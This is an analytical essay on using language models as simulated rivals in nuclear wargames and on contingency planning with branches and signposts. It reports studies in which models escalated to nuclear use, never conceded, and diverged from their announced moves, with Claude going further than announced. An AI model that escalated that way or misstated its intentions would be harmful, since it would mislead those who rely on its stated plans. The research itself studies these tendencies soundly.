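Few people know a rival's language, institutions and past decisions, and few of those who do can spare the time to play the same crisis repeatedly. Some planners therefore want a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the rival. A model is always available and can replay a crisis hundreds of times with no memory of earlier runs. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that human players differ in background and even in mood from day to day, and that no wargame with human players could be large enough to account for these differences.

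As with human players, though, extra runs are informative about the rival only if the model behaves as the rival would.

### How a run works

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes one of the most detailed simulations of this kind, built at King's College London. Two language models play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The prompt gives each model its leader's biography, a list of forces, an intelligence assessment of the opponent, and one of seven crises.

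On each turn, the model first assesses the situation and how far it can believe its opponent. It then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces an intended move and separately chooses its actual move from a menu of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gives each move a value between −95 and 1,000 but shows the models only the move's description. Both sides' moves take effect at the same time.

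The program then updates each side's forces and the balance of territory. Before the next turn, each model receives a record of what its opponent announced and did over the last five turns, plus any major deception before that. At nuclear levels, there is a 5% to 15% chance that an accident turns a move into a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident is told it was an accident.

The side that chose the more escalatory move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead wins the game outright.

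### What the models did in Payne's crises

Payne ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In 95% of them at least one side went as far as a tactical nuclear strike, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic one. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because the menu of moves ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, and a player that only made the threat could be counted as having gone as far as a strike.

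Threats seldom made an opponent comply. After a move at the nuclear level, which includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. After a tactical strike or anything more extreme, the figure was 18%. Opponents usually escalated instead. Those that de-escalated became less violent but made no concessions. The menu offered eight, the smallest of them a symbolic gesture, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

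The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time, though Gemini did so only 50% of the time. Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the range between a nuclear test and a tactical strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent that judged Claude by its overall record would have trusted its announcements too much in that higher range, where misplaced trust was most dangerous.

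GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight that had a deadline. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had judged GPT-5.2's resolve by how it acted when it had less to lose, much the same mistake American officials made when they relied on Iran's restraint in June 2025. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two.

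The rules make it less surprising that no player withdrew. A player gains territory by out-escalating its opponent, and negotiated settlements and civilian deaths don't affect the score. The crisis descriptions also encourage escalation. In one, looking weak will make allies defect, and in another, failing to strike first means certain destruction.

Payne replies that the three models played very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions can't have determined the outcome. That is a good argument about the differences between the models, but it does not apply to what all three had in common, which was that none of them ever made a concession.

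### How much depends on the instructions

Rivera and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) summarise the experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one of five models played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and occasionally to nuclear weapons, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and it was the only model without further training on people's ratings of its answers.

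League and Dawson expected the same result but did not get it at first. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over a disputed border and let the models set their own goals. The states avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, without the demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons.

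They ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since the players wrote their own moves and set their own goals. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

The third version has a more basic problem for a planner who wants to learn how much Red would bear before giving way. Telling the model playing Red to settle the dispute on its own terms largely amounts to telling it to be resolute, so the planner has already supplied much of the answer in the prompt.

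The same is true of instructions that make a model calmer. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate easily, and tried simple ways to restrain it. One was to lower the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
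|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write down how it will balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to write down strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users can control the tendency to escalate at no cost. They tested one model, with ten runs for each change, but the conclusion is reasonable for an adviser that is supposed to be cautious. That control is a problem for anyone who wants the model to stand in for a rival. If one added instruction can more than halve the escalation, the person who writes the prompt decides much of how aggressive the "rival" is. The temperature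 setting also has no counterpart in how Beijing or Tehran makes decisions.

### The same question asked five times

The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by specialists and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model received every prompt five times, with the options in a random order.

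All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asks a model once what Russia would do may therefore get a different answer by asking again. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers about escalation, which seems hard to reconcile with Payne's games, since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the difference arises because a game gives a player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. At 2% a turn, a player would do so at least once in 33% of 20-turn games. But GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike 64% of the time in Payne's games, so the scenarios, the scoring or the interaction between players probably mattered too.

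The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. The models threatened or used nuclear force in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, while the added sentences changed each model's rate by no more than about 8 percentage points. This is more encouraging for planners, because a good stand-in should behave differently for different rivals. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

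However, Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so it is unclear whether 31% is too high or too low for North Korea. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, with different scenarios and older models, in which the models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain.

Public documents are also a poor guide to what leaders would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models have learned from a literature that focuses on threats and resolve and has little on how to end a nuclear crisis. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while the private discussions in which officials doubt their own threats rarely reach a model's training data. This is Fearon's problem again, because training a model on more of a rival's statements mostly gives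 it more of what the rival wanted others to believe.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

Suppose a planner tests the challenge in the running example with 1,000 runs, and the model playing the rival yields in 900 of them. The margin of error is only about two percentage points, and the challenge seems worth 40 × 0.9 − 30 = +6. The planner then adds one sentence telling the rival to recover territory it considers its own. The model now yields in only 400 of 1,000 runs, and the challenge is worth 40 × 0.4 − 30 = −14.

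The planner can't tell from either result how likely the real rival is to yield. Averaging them would give 0.65, but only because the planner happened to run each prompt equally often. The planner has learned that the answer depends on whether the rival sees the territory as its own, and needs evidence about that from another source.

Panda and Reddie draw the stricter conclusion that games between models provide data about models, not people, and should not be called wargames. They would rather use models to write scenarios, sort through hundreds of pages of notes after a game, or help human players think of what an adversary might do. The last use does not require the model to predict how likely the rival is to make a move, because a planner can judge whether a suggested move is plausible whatever its source.

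### Two games at George Mason University

George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a simulated Taiwan crisis in December 2023, with GPT-4 and a human team separately acting as the American crisis council. In the scenario, Chinese forces had blocked help for a broken-down American destroyer. The human council threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly reacted to China's moves and looked for diplomatic ways to reduce tension.

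*Human vs. Machine* found the opposite in another US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Planners therefore can't correct a model's answers by assuming that models always escalate too much, or too little. The models in that study also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, a serious weakness in anything meant to imitate a particular rival.

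GPT-4 was more useful as a source of ideas. It suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support, none of which the human council had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these suggestions and often have adopted them. But GPT-4 did not answer some of the questions it was asked, and it kept nearly the same priorities throughout, while the human council shifted its focus from immediate provocations to longer-term aims.

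The China team attacked only when it faced GPT-4. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack, because the institute ran just one game and did not fully separate the team from the human council's discussions.

In the second game, in November 2025, the institute had the model play the rival. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced Russia, played by a model that Wolfe (2026) describes in *Playing the Adversary* as "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0". In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, in the Arctic. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the highest for Putin's government, and required the model to balance Russia's aims against a penalty for escalation that reflected the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

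The model's moves put considerable pressure on the NATO players. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. In response, some attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised the mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations from real Russian behaviour.

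The specialists did not recognise Russia's leadership in the model's behaviour. The model increased the pressure in small steps, sometimes regardless of what NATO did. It never made a direct nuclear threat, tried a private approach between heads of state, or did anything out of proportion. The specialists said real Russian leaders are more volatile, fear humiliation, and often take risks because they expect Western governments to back down first.

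The model's Russia was also too efficient. Its actions each turn were neatly coordinated, with none of the supply problems, corruption or false reports to superiors that hamper the real Russian state. The prompt left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and this may have made covert operations less aggressive than they should have been. The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia does not send there, and the Latvian attaché noticed that a treaty it cited for a "safety zone" did not provide for one.

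Wolfe traces much of the caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Putin's role but not his temperament. The proposed remedy is a detailed profile of the leader, including what he would see as a humiliation and how much risk he would then take. But someone has to write that profile. If the planner tells the model that Putin will accept great risks after a humiliation, the game can show what might follow, but it adds no evidence that he would accept those risks.

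The players also complained that they could not tell why Russia made its moves. The prompt asked for a short rationale, and the model usually described what a move would achieve, not which alternatives it had rejected. Wolfe recommends asking for the rejected alternatives every turn. That would make a run easier to criticise, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

### Forecasting real events

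A model can also forecast a rival's moves without playing a role. These forecasts are easier to check than a crisis game, as long as the events happen after the model's training. Asking a model whether Britain would fight in 1914 shows very little about its forecasting ability, because its training data includes the outcome.

Language models have quickly become better at forecasting. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news and then estimated probabilities. Its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd of human forecasters on the same questions (lower is better). In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions about armed conflict, economics and other subjects. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, who had outstanding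 records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Several generations of models have followed GPT-4.5, so the gap measured in 2025 is probably out of date.

If the superforecasters' probabilities were exactly right, a gap of 0.02 would mean that the model's were typically off by about 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is roughly 0.02. In the running example, an error of that size could lower an estimate from 0.8, which favours the challenge, to 0.66, which does not.

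Even a model that matched superforecasters overall might do badly on resolve, because most test questions are not about a government deciding whether to give way. Payne's games, in which models had to predict each other's moves, provide a small example of how a forecaster that is usually close can still miss a decisive move. Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on the scale that runs to 1,000, but 6% of them were at least 200 points too low, as were 11% of GPT-5.2's. Some of those misses decided games. In one, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which an accident turned into an all-out nuclear attack, and Gemini lost that same turn.

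### Which models the studies tested

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| National Security Institute, game of 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 |
| Elbaum and Panter, 2025 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |
| Wolfe, game of November 2025 | "ChatGPT 4.0" |
| Payne, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B |

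None of the studies in the table tested the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced in September 2026. Some habits may carry over from one generation to the next. Payne sees strong parallels with an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, in which older Gemini models were ruthless and OpenAI's were trusting even when opponents exploited them. But a planner who knew only the earlier result would have been badly surprised by GPT-5.2, which was restrained only until it faced a deadline. A planner who switches to a newer model can compare its answers with earlier ones only after rerunning the old prompts on it, including versions with a deadline.

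## How to plan for the case that the estimate is wrong

A challenger that correctly puts its rival's chance of yielding at 0.8 will still meet resistance one time in five. Red teams, wargames and forecasting models can make the estimate more accurate, but the challenger still needs a plan prepared in case the rival resists, and it must be able to carry out that plan without unacceptable losses.

### Branches, sequels and signposts

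Military planners prepare for wrong estimates by writing branches and sequels. A branch changes the current operation when an assumption fails. A sequel is the next operation, and planners may write separate ones for success, stalemate and defeat. Suppose a state blockades an island and expects the rival's garrison to leave within 30 days. If the country that hosts the state's patrol aircraft withdraws permission on day 10, moving them to another base is a branch. If the garrison is still there on day 31, the state's next operation is a sequel. The state also needs a sequel for success, because a rival that has just given up the island will watch whether the state keeps its promise to demand nothing more.

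The 2017 edition of *Joint Planning*, the main American planning manual, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of the campaign plans that direct a command's daily work. An officer who changes a campaign plan therefore has a reason to check the contingency plans attached to it.

Branches don't help if nobody notices that an assumption is failing. In the method Dewar and colleagues developed, planners identify their important and vulnerable assumptions, then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption has become more or less vulnerable. Planners have to make sure that an opponent isn't faking it. A shaping action is meant to prevent an assumption from failing, or to make it fail. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure.

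One assumption in the race plan was that the countries supplying chips and chipmaking machines would keep their controls on sales to the rival. A signpost that this assumption was failing could be the first Dutch licence for a type of machine that the Netherlands now withholds. The government could shape the outcome by compensating suppliers for lost sales, and hedge by developing defences against what a better-equipped rival might build. Another assumption was that the rival would not slow down, but the government would be glad if this one failed. Shaping would then mean trying to make it fail, perhaps by offering to open a data centre to foreign inspectors if the rival did the same.

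Hedging requires planners to treat an assumption as certain to fail, even when failure is only plausible, and to rewrite the plan around that failure. Dewar and colleagues suggest inventing a believable future in which the assumption has already failed, partly because this gets other people interested in how to respond. Planners can then ask what the organisation would have to do now to keep its options open.

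Dewar and colleagues concede that no one can prove a planning method works in the short term. Even following one plan for years would not prove it, unless a competing plan ran alongside. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and Army planners did. But people may also like a method because it makes them feel prepared, so the case for this one rests mainly on its logic.

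A usable branch specifies the failed assumption, the signpost, who decides, by when, and with what resources already in place. Planners can easily neglect the resources, for example by listing a second base without asking its owner whether they could use it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players facing a huge cyberattack wanted a detailed response plan and more resilient infrastructure ready before the crisis began.

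### What a prepared way out is worth

In the running example, the challenger gains 10 if the rival yields and loses 30 if it resists, so at a 0.7 chance of yielding the challenge is worth −2. Suppose a prepared way out costs 1, which the challenger pays whatever happens, and cuts the loss from resistance to 12. The challenge is then worth

10 × 0.7 − 12 × 0.3 − 1 = +2.4.

If the rival yields with probability p, a challenge with a way out is worth 22p − 13, so the break-even probability falls from 0.75 to 13/22, or about 0.59. The way out saves 18 each time the rival resists. It is therefore worth including unless the challenger is more than 94% sure that the rival will yield.

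A way out also makes more challenges look worthwhile. A government that sees a 0.65 chance of its rival yielding would go ahead with a challenge only if it had a way out. If the true chance is 0.55, the challenge loses 0.9 on average, so the government still has to check its estimate.

A rival that sees the challenger has a way out may hold on in the hope that the challenger will take it. A leader's public vow works as a signal because it makes retreat harder, so making retreat easier should weaken a threat. This objection is serious, but the effect would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit. The rival's chance of yielding would have to fall from 0.7 to 0.59 before the challenge was no better than doing nothing, and to 0.5 before it was no better than the original plan.

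The effect also depends on what the rival sees. Stockpiled fuel and a second base limit the challenger's losses by letting it carry on, which should discourage a rival that hoped to outlast it. A draft compromise limits losses by letting the challenger leave the contest, which may be what the rival is waiting for. The challenger can therefore display the stockpiles and keep the draft private, though any mediator or ally who has to help with the compromise may reveal it.

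### Two specimen branches

In the first of these invented cases, a state plans to escort merchant ships past a hostile coast using aircraft that fly from an ally's base. In the second, an AI developer has paused its largest training run for 12 weeks, hoping that its nearest competitor will hold back too.

| | The ally refuses its base | The competitor keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed assumption | The ally will allow armed flights within 48 hours of the request | The competitor will not start a larger training run during the pause |
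| Signpost | The state has no written permission for armed flights after 48 hours | The competitor announces such a run, or outside evaluators with access to the company report one |
| Who decides | The defence minister, or a named deputy if nobody can reach the minister | The board, after written advice from the heads of training and safety |
| By when | Within 12 hours, and before the first convoy sails | Within seven days |
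| Resources in place | An aircraft carrier within range, a signed refuelling agreement with another country, and shipping companies that have agreed to wait a week | Reserved computing power, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and finished tests of its safeguards |
| Action | Smaller convoys sail under the carrier's protection while talks with the ally continue | Training resumes only as far as the tested safeguards allow, and the company tells the competitor and the government why |

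The state counts silence as a refusal in its signpost because an embarrassed ally may never give a clear answer. The signpost also covers an ally that allows supply flights but not armed ones. The White House apparently had no such branch in its plan for the Strait of Hormuz when Saudi Arabia refused US aircraft access in May 2026.

The developer's branch resembles the competitor clauses in safety frameworks but adds a deadline and resources. The developer keeps its safeguards under this branch, because a competitor's recklessness does not make the developer's own model safer. Rumours and chip orders do not trigger it, since a company may buy chips to serve customers. The developer has good reason to publish the branch, because a competitor that wants the pause to last will then know what would end it.

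Such a branch can make restraint much easier to justify. In the earlier two-company example, speeding up was worth −6, and holding back was better only if the chance s that the competitor would also slow down was above 0.4. If a branch lowers the developer's payoff by 1 but halves the loss of 10 from a competitor that presses on, holding back is worth −1 − 5(1 − s), or −6 + 5s, which beats speeding up whenever s is above zero. But the developer has to find out in time that the competitor is pressing on. If the competitor can hide its training run for six months, most of the loss will already have happened.

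### Revising a war plan as the rival reveals itself

Branches cover failures that planners foresaw, but a long war will also produce evidence about resolve that they did not foresee. Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries*, their summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. A theory of victory is the reasoning that connects a side's actions to the result it wants. They argue that no single theory can discourage escalation, encourage de-escalation and end a war on good terms, and that each side has to adapt its theory as the others' choices reveal their judgments, resolve and misperceptions.

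The workshop used a wargame in which Russia entered a Baltic state and used nuclear weapons, North Korea attacked the South, and China prepared to invade Taiwan. At three points, each side could escalate, de-escalate, carry on or give up the issue in dispute. At the first point, half of the US players escalated, with a clear preference for conventional weapons. The adversaries generally took this restraint for weakness and carried on fighting.

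At the second point the American side mostly carried on without escalating, and China and Russia eased off. The American players took this as a sign that persistence was working and carried on. But Russia had eased off only to gain time, and it launched a campaign to take Kyiv. China attacked Taiwan and sank an American aircraft carrier with a nuclear weapon, while North Korea tried to end its war.

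The American players used their adversaries' choices as evidence, as Buchanan and colleagues recommend, but still drew the wrong conclusion about Russia. An army may pull back because it is giving up or because it is regrouping, so a pullback is weak evidence for either. The players would have learned more from a step that a regrouping army would refuse to take, such as handing over the depots it needed for a new offensive.

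Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that no course of action consistently worked best. American escalation sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed disastrously. Participants found it hard to tell whether a theory that failed in a game was wrong or badly applied, and they never settled which American theory was the most viable. Changing course in one war can also cause trouble in another. In the game, the decision to answer Russia with conventional weapons alone encouraged more risk-taking in Asia. The advice to adapt is sensible, but a government also has to decide beforehand what would count as evidence of falling resolve.

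### A hedge that does not depend on who leads

A state can also prepare for an AI race in a way that depends less on forecasting its rival. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Protected data centres make a preventive attack less attractive if the United States leads, and countermeasures limit what a rival can do with its advantage if the United States falls behind.

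*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, lists five assumptions that a sprint to AGI relies on and that Rideout is meant to do without: the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If each independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only 33%.

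The earlier example of a preventive attack shows how much protection could matter. The attacker gained 10 if its rival gave up the project, which had probability p, and lost 30 if the rival resisted and rebuilt. It would lose 100 if the rival gained a decisive advantage and used it. Attacking is then the better choice when the probability of that disaster is above

(30 − 40p) / 100p.

At p = 0.5 this gives the earlier threshold of 0.2. If backup sites and hardened data centres cut p to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues implies that protection, unlike a threat to retaliate, also works against a saboteur nobody can identify.

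Rideout's greatest weakness is that it may fail if AI improves itself very fast. A country that survives the transition with its data centres intact could still fall too far behind for its defences to matter. Fearon's chapter in the same collection gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could not realistically test the operation and the defender could use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably and keep key systems off computer networks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, replies that these measures would only delay the point at which a nuclear state without a comparable AI base loses its power. Rideout therefore depends on how large the lead becomes, whichever country holds it.

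*Analytical Evaluation Report* also finds a contradiction in the strategy. By its account, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet propose an intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because most new weapons need testing, production and training, which leave more traces than progress inside a laboratory. A cyberweapon, however, may leave very few traces. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* wanted a quick way to assess whether a rival's breakthrough would bring a lasting advantage, which would be much harder than spotting dangerous uses.

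The post's author also objects that the strategy never defines AGI precisely enough for a government to recognise when the transition begins. This matters less for hardened data centres, which would be useful whatever people call the technology. Another criticism is that Beijing might see hardened data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, so the United States would probably have to combine protection with assurances of restraint. Another is that spreading out computing and protecting infrastructure would take money and engineers away from development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one if AI accidents become normal. The argument rests on scenarios, so it shows how the spending might pay off but not how likely that is.

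### How branches fail

Many signposts are too vague to act on. Livermore participants thought that the United States would reach its limit once its alliances fractured, support at home eroded and the risks of escalation dominated. All three conditions could be partly true for months while leaders argued about whether they had been met. A signpost such as "two of our five main allies have withdrawn their forces" would be much harder to argue about.

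The figure of +2.4 assumes that the challenger always recognises resistance in time and never sees it where there is none, but even a precise signpost is sometimes wrong. If the signpost appears in 80% of the cases in which the rival would resist and 10% of those in which it would yield, then in 100 such crises the challenger gains 10 in 63. It loses 12 in the 31 crises in which it takes the way out, of which 24 are cases of real resistance and seven are false alarms. It loses 30 in the remaining six. With a further loss of 1 in every crisis for the way out, its average loss is 0.22, which is better than −2 but slightly worse than doing nothing.

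Leaders may also dismiss an agreed signpost as noise. In the spring of 1973, Egyptian preparations led Israel to raise its alert, and no attack came. When Egypt massed forces again that October under cover of an exercise, Israeli military intelligence considered war unlikely until shortly before the attack. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not fight without weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, so they gave little weight to the troops at the Suez Canal.

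Planners can make this mistake less likely by writing down how many false alarms they expect. In the example, seven of the 31 alarms are false, so one false alarm is no reason to ignore the next. When the signpost appears, the rival has a 77% chance of resisting, so staying is worth about −21 and leaving is worth −12. If leaders act on the signpost only half the time, the plan's average value falls from −0.22 to about −1.6, and the way out was hardly worth preparing.

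Sunk costs also keep leaders from taking a way out. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide research money between parts of a company. Students gave more to a part that had done badly when they had chosen to fund it themselves than when someone else had. In July 1965 the American diplomat George Ball warned President Johnson that heavy casualties in Vietnam would make it almost impossible for the United States to stop short of its full aims without humiliation.

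In the running example, staying is the better choice only if the rival is still more than 45% likely to yield, because 40 × 0.45 − 30 = −12, which is the payoff from backing down. Money already spent and lives already lost don't change that comparison. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that backing down invites new challenges, so planners should include that future loss in the 12 before the challenge begins. It also helps to give the decision to someone who did not launch the plan, and to require a written explanation from anyone who wants to continue after the signpost has appeared.
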